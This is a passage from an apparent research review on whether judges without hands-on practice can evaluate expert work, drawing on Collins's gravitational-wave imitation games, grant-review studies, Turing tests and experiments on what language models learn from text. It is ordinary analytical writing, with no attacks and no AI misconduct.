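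The table's results on judging are more relevant to oversight. Blind and sighted judges were each better at recognising members of their own group. The blind judges' score of 0.24 for recognising sighted people was not reliably different from guessing, although according to Collins and Evans's theory, a lifetime of conversation with sighted people should have taught them what a sighted person sounds like. Of the judges in the experiment, the mobility specialists most resemble a reviewer who knows a practice well without doing it. They scored between the other two groups at spotting sighted pretenders, but the difference between them and the other sighted judges was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with the specialists having no advantage over those judges, or one as large as the blind judges had.

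Some of the judges' success in spotting sighted imitators may also have come from the length of the accounts. Genuine blind accounts averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184, so a judge who trusted the longer accounts would have done quite well. Length can't explain how sighted judges caught the blind pretenders, whose accounts were only slightly shorter than the genuine sighted ones (77 words against 85).

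### Seven questions for nine physicists

Passing as a gravitational-wave physicist requires fluency in a language that people learn only as adults. Collins tried to do this himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and an intermediary emailed them to Collins and to another physicist in the field, hiding their addresses. The rules excluded mathematical questions. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists, who knew that one set of answers was by Collins, then read both sets and tried to identify his. Unlike judges in the standard game, they could not ask questions themselves.

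*Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006) quotes some of the questions. One was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Another would be hard to bluff through with a remembered phrase. It was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave if a detector's end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges.

Seven of the nine physicists could not decide, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gave the same count. (Rivelles, and the physicist Chad Orzel on his blog, wrote that seven had chosen Collins, which does not match Collins's own accounts.)

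None of the nine judges picked the real physicist, but the panel was small. If 28% of gravitational-wave physicists could have spotted Collins, a panel of nine would contain none of them about one time in twenty. Collins was also compared with only one physicist, and one who wrote more clearly or less clearly might have changed the votes.

Orzel was unimpressed in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (2006). He pointed out that good science writers explain physics without having science degrees, so he wasn't surprised that someone could answer half a dozen qualitative questions. Collins could not have calculated the signal that LIGO should expect from an odd arrangement of colliding neutron stars. Orzel also reported that judges who preferred Collins's answers did so because the physicist used more jargon and seemed to be trying to impress, which would mean that Collins succeeded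 partly because the physicist didn't sound like a physicist to them.

The objection about calculation limits what the test can show but doesn't invalidate it, because Collins had claimed only that an outsider could learn to understand the field, not that he could do its calculations. For oversight, the bigger limitation is that the game tested Collins's own answers and didn't test whether he could judge anyone else's.

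### Marking the second game

Collins's second game also tested that. He had once gone to nearly all of the field's meetings, but by 2015 he was going to about one a year, and he wanted to know how much expertise he had lost. A physics professor at Cardiff who had helped with the first game wrote eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times more powerful. Another asked which telescopes astronomers should use if an alert reached them a day after the event.

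The nine respondents were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Each gave eight answers, and the markers received all 72 in random order. They scored an answer 4 if the respondent seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if they seemed to understand it, 2 if they were unconvincing and 1 if they seemed not to know it. A respondent's total could run from 8 to 32.

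Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, as did Collins and two pairs of social scientists, one pair familiar with his work and one not. He later added two physicists from neighbouring fields, one in theoretical optics and one in particle physics, at a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern. The averages below come from Collins, and the last column shows the gravitational-wave physicists' average minus that of the neighbouring physicists.

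| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists | Neighbouring physicists | Social scientists | Collins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 | 8 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 10 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 | 4 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 2 |
| One outside physicist | 25 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 7 |
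| The other outside physicist | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 | 1 |

In the top row, practitioners rated Collins close to their peers and well above physicists in neighbouring fields, which is the result he was looking for.

The last column of the table compares how well the judges told the two groups apart. The practitioners' gap of 8 equals a full step on the four-point scale for every question. Collins, who had never done the physics, separated the groups by even more, which is the best evidence from these games that somebody can evaluate expert answers without practising. The gap for the social scientists who knew his work was half the practitioners'. Collins says all experts look the same to people like the other two, who gave everybody between 17 and 20, close to the total from scoring every answer in the middle of the scale.

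So far, the ability to tell specialists from neighbours seems to grow with contact with the field, but the results from the two outside physicists make this pattern much less clear. One physicist's gap between the groups was within a mark of the practitioners' gap, while the other barely separated the groups at all, so their average gap of 4 represents neither of them well.

The more discriminating of the pair was also the only marker to score Collins far below the gravitational-wave physicists, at 19 against 25. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether style had played a role. This physicist may also have noticed thin physics in answers that specialists accepted because they sounded familiar, but one marker's scores are not enough to tell.

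A judge can separate specialists from non-specialists by a wide gap and still be unreliable in other respects. Collins did this well, but he was too severe on the specialists and wrong about who was at the top. Suppose a respondent needed 24 marks to pass, an average of "understands". By Collins's marks, the gravitational-wave physicists would have failed with an average of 23, while Collins himself would have passed with 28. The practitioners would have passed both and put their peers slightly ahead.

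Collins marked the answers four months after writing his own and recognised only two of his, so vanity is not the obvious explanation. But he still held most of the beliefs he had when he wrote them, so his answers looked right to him. These are correlated errors, meaning mistakes that the judge and the author of the work tend to make on the same items. Hiding the author's name does not remove them.

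These results come from very few people. The two outside physicists' gaps differ by 6 marks, the same as the difference between the four practitioners and the two least informed social scientists. Since two people with similar training can differ that much, the difference between the groups may only reflect who agreed to take part. The table also averages the four practitioners together, so it doesn't show how closely they agreed with one another. Without that information, it is hard to say how much worse than a practitioner any other marker was.

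The neighbouring physicists did no marking, although their judgments would have been the most informative because they resemble the reviewers a funding agency might find. The one who did best told Collins that the answers drew on seminars, semi-popular articles and papers read while serving on peer-review and policy committees. Practitioners nevertheless gave the neighbouring physicists' answers an average mark of only 2.4, not far above "unconvincing". The neighbouring physicists might have marked other people's answers better than they wrote their own.

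### Gravity gradients and fading expertise

One of the eight questions was which sources of noise the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, would reduce by sitting underground and running at very low temperatures. Collins thought the most important reason for building underground was "gravity gradients", small changes in the gravitational pull on the mirrors when nearby matter moves or changes density. He reasoned that wind changes the density of the air, and that even a shallow depth of rock would put some distance between the air and the mirrors.

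The physicists' answers did not agree with his, so he marked them down as wrong. After many inquiries, he found that his account had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since worked out that the effect of the wind was small. The serious problem is tiny ripples in the ground's surface caused by seismic noise. Escaping them requires going much deeper, and few people were considering this because there were other ways to compensate.

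One outdated belief thus led Collins to approve his own wrong answer and mark down several correct ones. In a review, the same belief would cause the reviewer to miss one error and raise several false alarms, while feeling confident throughout.

Collins also found that he had become weak on how a detector's low-frequency performance affects what it can measure about a pair of merging stars. He estimated that with his old level of contact he would have given the physicists two or three more marks, and he thought he had overmarked himself by about the same amount. Those corrections would bring him roughly level with the physicists. However, he made them himself after he knew who had written what, and he looked hardest at the marks that had surprised him.

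The two games can't be used to measure how fast Collins's expertise faded, because one was scored in votes and the other in marks. The practitioners' score of 25 suggests that he had lost little, but Collins believed the test understated the loss. He thought that short conversations would repair the technical gaps, but that relearning whose opinions to trust would take years.

Collins calls the wind episode an iconic example of how interactional expertise decays. His knowledge had gone stale, but he could have updated it by reading as well as by conversation. He quotes a review article from 2000 that lists tides and weather as the cause, and one from 2011 that lists seismic surface waves as the dominant source. The correction had been in print for about four years when he made his mistake, so someone who had stopped visiting laboratories but kept up with the reviews could have avoided it.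 A language model trained on both articles could also have avoided it, provided it gave more weight to the later one.

### What the rules left out

The ban on mathematics seriously limits what the game can show about oversight, because reviewers need to catch wrong calculations. The first game also excluded personal questions, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate and what he wore. The organisers edited out obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. These restrictions are fair in a test of technical understanding, but they mean that passing is weak evidence of how Collins would have done in an open conversation, where physicists could have asked anything.

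Few people could repeat Collins's preparation. He conducted his first interviews in the field in 1972, and before the first game he had spent nearly ten years in intense contact with its members, often taking more than six flights a year to their meetings. Collins and Evans accept that such immersion is mostly impossible, and they do not require everyone with interactional expertise to pass an imitation game. Nobody in these games had prepared for only a few months, which is closer to what a working reviewer could manage.

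Collins was the main subject of both physics games and interpreted the results, and in the second game he was also one of the markers. The professor who wrote the second set of questions worked at Collins's university. None of this implies that anyone cheated, and Collins published marks that embarrassed him. But he chose whom to invite and which surprising marks to investigate, and with so few participants, those choices could affect the conclusions.

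The answers were also easier to mark than most of what reviewers read. The questions called for explanations of matters on which practitioners mostly agreed already, so a practitioner could compare each answer with that shared view. A reviewer of a new detector design has no agreed answer to compare it with, and may be reading a claim that nobody else has checked.

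## Studies of reviewers and managers who judge work they do not practise

Grant reviewers make harder judgments than Collins's markers did, and they make enough of them for statistical analysis. Scientists read about 20,000 grant applications a year for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). No reviewer specialises in everything their committee scores. Researchers can check the scores a few years later against what the applicants published.

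However, nearly all the reviewers in these studies are working scientists. The studies compare reviewers whose own work resembles a proposal with reviewers who do something else in the same broad area, so they don't show how well someone with no scientific practice would judge it. A reviewer who has published on a topic has done the work, read the papers and talked with the people involved, and none of these studies separates the effects of the three.

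### Reviewers who had cited the applicant

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li examined 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant. Li counted an applicant as "related" to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so related applicants would do well even with a perfectly fair committee. To account for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and usually take on eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members take one or two and have less influence. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles.

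She measured an application's quality by counting citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic soon after the review. This works for rejected applications too, because the grant requires so much preliminary data that applicants often publish the work anyway.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias rather than the quality of the application. But these members also made the committee better at recognising quality. If an application's papers later earned 100 more citations, its chance of funding was 0.67 points higher when no permanent member was related to the applicant, and 1.09 points higher when one was. A weak applicant could therefore be less likely to get funding with a reviewer who knew the area.

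Li's model shows why a committee might accept some bias. Suppose the committee wants to fund applications whose quality *Q* is likely to exceed a bar *U*. An unrelated reviewer recommends an application if E(*Q* | signal) > *U*, where the signal is what the reviewer learns from reading the application. A related reviewer gets a more precise signal but also a private benefit *B* from seeing their own area funded, so they recommend any application with E(*Q* | signal) > *U* − *B*. If *B* is small, the committee should follow the related reviewer's advice and accept a few applications that fall just short of the bar. If *B* is too large, the recommendation no longer shows that an application is worth funding, and the committee should ignore it.

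At the NIH, the benefit of reviewers' extra knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. When Li simulated decisions without the influence of related permanent members, 2,500 applications changed outcome and the funded research earned 2–3% fewer citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The simulation probably understates what a committee with no specialists would lose, because it doesn't remove whatever related temporary members contributed.

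Citations are an imperfect measure here because they come from the same community whose preferences Li was trying to measure. Applicants in a fashionable area may win both more grants and more citations. Li also considered whether reviewers who looked biased were really recognising undervalued work in their own area. If so, citations should have predicted those reviewers' decisions less well, but they predicted them better.

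The differences between committees were larger than the effect of closeness. At the median committee, an application one standard deviation better than another was 6.3% more likely to win funding, and at a committee at the 75th percentile it was 13.3% more likely. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to succeed, perhaps because those committees favoured something else, such as new investigators. Removing the effect of related members lowered the median only from 6.3% to 4.7%.

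### Specialists as harsher markers

Li had to work with existing committees, but Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. A US medical school invited short research proposals on endocrine disease and received 150. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished medical researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard subject keywords, and the team measured a reviewer's distance from a proposal by comparing its keywords with those on the reviewer's own papers.

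Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant reviewers did, after adjustment for how strict each reviewer was in general. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more. Most readers can see a proposal's merits but not its feasibility problems, so most of what only a specialist notices counts against it. Severity rose steadily with closeness, which is evidence against rivalry as the explanation, because rivalry should have made severity jump for the very closest proposals.

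Li found the opposite, in a setting that differed in several ways. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications in committee. They had also cited the applicants they were close to, which usually means finding someone's work useful, whereas a reviewer who merely shares keywords with a proposal may as easily be a sceptic as an admirer. Specialists may judge a proposal's details harshly but favour research programmes they have built on. That would explain both results, but neither study tests it.

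Collins uses the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to describe how science looks from outside. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explains that the further people are from the real work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks to them. The experiment supports half of this. Distant reviewers gave higher scores than close reviewers, but their scores were no more spread out, which they should have been if distance also made bad work look worse. All the reviewers were medical researchers, though, and Collins was thinking of people much further from the work.

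Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of how good the proposals really were, so their results can't show that the specialists were right. The specialists' ranking differed from the average ranking by about 32 places per proposal. This gap is less damaging to the generalists than it looks, because two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places, and individual scores were noisy enough to account for a good part of the 32. When the team removed some of the noise, the two rankings of the better proposals differed more. This suggests that specialists notice distinctions among good proposals that others miss, though it could also mean that they share a taste.

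Reviewers who worked close to a proposal's topic and those who worked far from it both gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which combined keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. This may reflect a bias against novelty, but the team could not rule out that novel ideas are worse on average.

### Whose scores came true

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, had individual reviewers' scores together with later results, a combination that both earlier studies lacked. They studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and followed the funded projects for at least five years. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's publications.

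Only scores from reviewers who knew the specific topic predicted later publications, citations and wider attention. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores did not predict these outcomes any better. These results are the most direct evidence that general scientific ability does not replace knowledge of the topic.

The specialists were accurate about the proposals they scored worst and often badly wrong about those they scored best. Some overestimation at the top is unavoidable, because a proposal with the highest score can only match its prediction or fall short of it. The same limit applies in reverse to proposals with the lowest score, which can only match or beat their prediction, yet the specialists' errors there were small. Funders therefore have more reason to trust a specialist's low score than a high one.

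The foundation did not assign proposals to reviewers at random, so specialists may have received more mainstream proposals, whose results are easier to predict. Results also exist only for funded projects. The correction for this assumes that a reviewer's workload affected which proposals were funded but not how the research turned out.

A study of Italian academics has a cleaner design but addresses a slightly different question, whether stronger researchers judge better. Academics in Italy need a national qualification before promotion, and a computer draws the five members of each committee from eligible volunteers in the field. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, used about 60,000 applications to compare committees that drew stronger and weaker researchers. Replacing an average member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation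 stronger cut a candidate's chance of success by 1.5 percentage points, from 37%. The candidates passed by the stronger committees went on to earn more citations. Among those who qualified as associate professors, the share who became full professors within ten years rose by about one point, from 17%.

A strong record helped in Italy, but publishing in a famous journal did not help at Novo Nordisk. The Italian committees cover 184 narrow fields, so their members already knew the subject. A strong record may add to such knowledge without being able to replace it. The Italian result is also partly circular, because the stronger researchers gave more weight to the impact of a candidate's papers, and the study then judged their choices partly by citations.

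Serving on an Italian committee reduced a researcher's output by about 20% of a typical year's publications, and those with the strongest publication records were the least willing to volunteer again. The available reviewers will therefore often be weaker than the ones an institution would like.

### Managers who practised something else

Collins's case for fluent outsiders rests mainly on the managers of technical projects. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, reported interviews with two directors of large scientific projects. The directors had to make technical decisions in sciences to which they had never contributed, and the scientists who did contribute had to respect those decisions. Collins and Sanders argue that the directors combined interactional expertise with "referred expertise", which is experience of practising one field applied indirectly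 in another. For example, someone who has built a particle detector may have a good sense of when a telescope's schedule is unrealistic.

Two interviews can show how managers think they manage, but not whether they manage well. There was also no comparison with managers without such experience, who are rare in this line of work. Eggleton (2018) notes that managers of very large science projects generally train in the scientific disciplines. Gary Sanders, the paper's co-author, earned a doctorate in high-energy physics and worked on accelerator experiments before managing LIGO and later the Thirty Meter Telescope, according to Cohen (1998), in *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview*.

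Collins and Evans later wrote that it was unclear whether managers rely on talk alone or on referred expertise, and that the difference did not seem to matter very much. It matters a great deal for oversight by language models, because if managers succeed by drawing on experimental work they once did themselves, their success is no evidence that a judge who has never done any could replace them.

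*Lessons Learned from Sloan Digital Sky Survey Operations* (2008), an account of running a large astronomical survey, says professional managers are good at scheduling, logistics and evaluating personnel, but less able to make good compromises between logistical and scientific needs. Another telescope project responded to this problem by pairing a scientist with a manager in every management position.

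The management researcher Amanda Goodall has studied whether hospitals perform better with physicians in charge. Comparing physician-led hospitals with others is not enough to answer this, because successful hospitals may find it easier to recruit eminent physicians. Even if physicians lead better, a heart surgeon who runs a hospital does not practise most of the medicine in it, so the result would support the value of referred expertise, which is expertise from one field applied in another.

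In Next Big Idea Club's *Credible*, a summary of her book, Goodall argues more generally that bosses who understand an employee's job set appropriate goals and give informed feedback. Google's internal research seems to point the other way, since it ranked technical expertise last among eight behaviours of good managers, according to Fortune's *Why bosses don't need to know all the answers* (2011). But Fortune also says that people usually become managers because they were good at the work. If nearly all of Google's managers already had enough technical skill, differences in skill would matter little, and the ranking would not show how a manager with none would do.

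### What generalists can do, and what props them up

Franzoni and colleagues give the example of a proposal that claims its method is the best way to attack a problem. A reviewer who doesn't know the method has to accept the claim on trust. One who knows the method but not the field can tell whether the plan is feasible, but not whether it is better than what other groups have tried. Only someone who knows both can make that comparison. Reviewers should therefore still be able to find technical errors outside their own field if they know the methods, though the specialists in Boudreau's study gave harsher scores, which suggests that generalists still miss some problems.

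Committees whose members mostly work on something else can tell clearly good work from clearly bad work, but ranking good work against excellent work is much harder, even for committees that include specialists. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, assembled the later publications, citations and patents of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers*, Casadevall and colleagues reanalysed the NIH data and found that panels could separate the top fifth of grants from the bottom half, but that later citations differed very little within the top fifth. A model that cannot rank strong proposals may therefore be no worse than the committee it would assist.

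Institutions also give generalists help, such as the applicant's track record, which NIH reviewers score alongside the proposal. In Li's comparison of committees, which held past records constant, the median committee still favoured the better application, but the worst committees did not. The median committee's members therefore added information that was not available from the applicant's publication list.

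Reviewers can also draw on second opinions. At the NIH, up to three reviewers first assess each application, and the full committee then discusses and scores those that pass. At Novo Nordisk, specialists' scores carried more weight in the final decision, which suggests that the process deferred to people who knew the topic. But hearing from colleagues can also just make reviewers more negative. In the experiments in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones, and it made no measurable difference whether the other evaluators came from a similar field.

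Institutions make the least use of later results. NIH grant holders have to apply for renewal every three to five years, so the agency learns how their projects turned out. It could use these results to find out which reviewers had judged well, but in the period Li studied, it destroyed the record of each reviewer's scores after the meeting.

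## Experiments on what models learn from text about practice

Nearly every reviewer and manager in those studies had practised some science, so we cannot tell from their records how well someone would judge scientific work after learning from language alone. Language models are closer to having learned that way, although many were also trained on images, and all the leading ones were trained on people's ratings of their answers.

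### Passing as a person

The best-known experiments of this kind are Turing tests, which resemble the Cardiff imitation game except that the pretender is a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After five minutes, judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models also passed in a replication with 15-minute conversations.

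This is poor evidence that a model could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. The judges were undergraduates and online workers, who made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The winning instructions were to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and does not have "expansive world knowledge". Without this character in its instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Judges also tended to be right when they identified a player as human because the player didn't know something, so showing expertise could have made a model lose. Bergen now describes the test as a measure of "humanlikeness".

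The undergraduates are the closest this experiment has to insiders, since they were trying to recognise fellow students and could ask about slang or places to have lunch. They did better than the online workers when GPT-4.5 wasn't playing the teenage character, with the model fooling them in 28% of games and the online workers in 42%. Collins and Evans would expect insiders to have this advantage. But when the model played the character, the undergraduates still chose it over a real student in 69% of games. Its prompt helped by listing the current psychology courses.

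A specialist version of the test would need to separate expertise from humanlikeness. A physicist questioning a model live might identify it by its typing speed or its knowledge of medieval law, without finding any fault in its physics. Collins's second game avoided this problem by having markers score how well each respondent seemed to understand the field. Physicists could mark a model's answers in the same way, mixed with answers from specialists and from physicists in neighbouring fields. The marks physicists gave GPT-5.1 in Collins's study of fringe science do not show whether a specialist would have scored higher. Even if a model matched the specialists, that would show only that it can talk like them. Collins came close to talking like a specialist, but then marked down correct answers because of an outdated belief about wind.

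### Smell, touch and movement

Practical work often depends on how things look, feel and move. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much models know about these qualities for ordinary words. They used about 4,400 English words that people had already rated, for example on how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving the torso. They gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the team asked instead how much "human beings" experience each word. The changed question suits oversight better, because a reviewer needs to know what a practitioner would feel but doesn't need to feel it.

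The researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on all seven general qualities, such as pleasantness and size, but on only four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of bodily action. The other three models agreed less well with people than people did with each other on every sense and kind of action.

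GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in rating qualities that people associate with sight. How strongly people associate a quality with sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. This suggests that training on images helps, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and some qualities had more room for improvement. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness already had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings. For how concrete a word is, a quality closely tied to sight, the correlation was 0.71 with GPT-3.5 and 0.93 with GPT-4.

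The finding about the senses is already out of date. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 newer models rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities and compared the ratings with people's. On the five sensory qualities, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had correlations of 0.85 to 0.88 with people's ratings. Size made a large difference within model families. Llama 3.1's correlation was −0.16 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 0.73 with 70 billion.

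A model can learn a great deal from text, without images, about how people perceive things, much as people born blind learn about colour from conversation. Qwen3 8B, a small text-only model, reached 0.81 on the senses. The version of the same size that had trained on images reached only 0.30, but the two may differ in other parts of their training, so this does not mean that images do harm.

The models are still weak on movement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at only 0.12, and larger models were not reliably better. We would expect this weakness from the philosopher Evan Selinger's argument about the body. It is also evidence against the models having simply memorised the published ratings, since those include movement. However, the movement score comes from a single question about whether the rater relates a word to self-motion. The best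 score, 0.69, came from Gemma 3 12B, a small model that did far worse than Gemini on the senses. Gemma is unlikely to know more about movement than Gemini does, so part of the weakness may come from how models interpret the question.

A training experiment also suggests that a model's ratings can understate what it has learned. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on an evaluation set of 1,572. Before this training, its ratings of how visual a word is had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though the model can process images. Afterwards, its correlation with people's ratings exceeded 0.8 on seven of 11 qualities. Learning how people rate "flower" can't teach a model how much "engine" involves hearing, so the model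 must have learned most of what it needed in its earlier training. The extra ratings probably taught it how to express that knowledge on a scale. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved the English ratings, including those for movement, which the Dutch ratings did not cover.

When Wu and colleagues trained the model on similar material written as questions and answers, its ratings hardly improved, and on five of the 11 qualities they were no better than before. So a developer who trains a model to answer questions about laboratory work can't assume that it will also grade that work well.

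All these tests use everyday vocabulary. People have written a lot about the smell of flowers but very little about how much grease to put on a silk thread. The results make it less plausible that a model needs its own senses to know about perception. They don't show whether text contains enough about the feel of specialist work for a model to learn it, since fewer people do such work and hardly anyone describes it.

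### What comes to mind unprompted

When a model rates a word on a named quality, someone else has already decided what matters, as with a reviewer's checklist. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested what models bring up by themselves. They asked models for four properties or situations that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. (The instructions gave hug, friends, joy and sun as examples for "sympathy".) They sorted the replies into things people sense or do, inner states, social situations and verbal associations. The models named fewer inner states, such as feelings, and more verbal associations than people do.

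The researchers then measured how closely a model's mix of properties for each word matched people's. The best model reached a correlation of 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In a second experiment, the task was to give clues that would help a partner guess a word. The best model reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 between two groups of people. On the 93 words used in both the rating and listing tasks, the same models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

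That ceiling of 0.92 is a harsh standard because it is the correlation between two panels' averages. If the averages of two panels of *k* people correlate at *R*, one person's answers correlate with another's at about *r* = *R*/(*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*), and with a panel's average at about √(*rR*). The clue experiment had about 30 people per word, so *r* is about 0.28, and a typical person's answers would correlate with the panel's average at only about 0.5. The best model's 0.37 is still lower, even though it averages ten attempts, but it is much closer to 0.5 than to 0.92.

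The difference between rating and listing matters more for oversight than the unusual associations with "justice", which are not mistakes and may not make a model a worse reviewer. An author who has overlooked a source of noise will not ask the reviewer about it, so the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne ran a small experiment on this kind of failure using the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three.

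In their version, the few survivors of an apocalypse are playing the game. A goat provides milk and meat, while a car without petrol is useless, so a survivor might well prefer the goat. A contestant who wants the goat should keep the first box, which contains one two times in three. In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne put the question to 20 models, and all of them recommended switching. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none addressed whether it might change which prize was worth having. Claude's answer mentioned that resources would be limited, but added that "the math remains the same".

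By contrast, all ten human answers that Collins and Thorne analysed mentioned the value of the goat. They had received 14 replies and excluded four. Two were a bare "yes" and a bare "no", without the explanation that the researchers had wanted but may not have asked for clearly enough. The other two focused on disputing the solution to the original puzzle. These exclusions favour the humans, because the researchers excluded people for missing the point but not models. If all four were counted as failures, the result would still be 10 successes out of 14 for the people and none out of 20 for the models.

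A more serious problem is that the people had an advantage. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to them, which is a strong hint that something in the next version matters. The models received only the altered version. The 20 models were also less varied than their number suggests, since 14 came from four developers. "Should they change?" also has no single right answer when the puzzle leaves out what the contestant wants. The models' mistake was to assume, without saying so, that the contestant preferred the car.

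The models avoided a mistake that two of the ten people made, which was to think that the remaining boxes had equal odds. This is the classic mistake in the original puzzle. In this case a person and a model working together could have corrected each other, because they made different errors.

Collins and Thorne think models improve on such puzzles only once people have written about them. They cite a version with glass doors, which let the contestant see the car. ChatGPT got this wrong in 2023 and right about a year later, by which time people had presumably discussed it online. But Collins also tried his own version, in which the doors were solid but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is evidence against their explanation, unless a similar puzzle had already been published.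 Perhaps the models had learned to look for clues about where the car was, but not to question whether anyone would want it.

Newer models have replaced all those tested. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the apocalypse differently within a year or two of publication, because the answer would then be in print. A current model could therefore pass because it reasons better or because it has read about the experiment. A fair retest would need unpublished puzzles and would give people and models the same introduction.

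Collins, Thorne and their colleagues have since sorted the failures of language models into 13 kinds, which they trace mainly to where models get their information. Three are failures of reflexivity, such as making a claim without first assessing whether one has the expertise to make it. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The failures of reflexivity matter most for knowing when to defer, which Collins managed in his argument with the director of LIGO. The group illustrates each kind with an example, which is useful for designing tests but does not show how often models fail in that way or whether people do so less often.

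### Teaching rules drawn from tutors' replies

Experts' actions can show some of what they know but leave out of their explanations. In a tutoring experiment, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested whether a model could recover this knowledge. GPT-4o read 320 excerpts from online mathematics lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt showed a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply that an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o then wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The comparison was a three-step guide that earlier researchers had based on interviews with four expert tutors.

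The team then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave each person one of several guides or no guide, and asked them each to reply to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows the experts' average lead over the novices in each group, so a smaller number means the novices did better.

| Guidance for the novices | Novices | Experts' lead (points) |
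|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without access to the lessons | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the lessons, with a limit of three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the lessons, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the unrestricted guide from the lessons scored 0.52 points better, relative to the experts, than novices with the guide from the experts' interviews. About four fifths of that came from scores for caring, where the difference was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was about 0.2 points and not statistically significant. The second of the eight steps in the guide from the lessons was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The guide from the interviews mentioned encouragement only as one option among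 many. The experts' account thus left out a habit that was easy to state and copy, which is a modest kind of tacit knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned more from the lessons than politeness. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using either its guide from the lessons or general advice from college websites on how to correct students. Overall scores were similar, but replies based on the lessons scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, gained nothing from reading the lessons, so the ability to learn from them seems to depend on how capable the model is.

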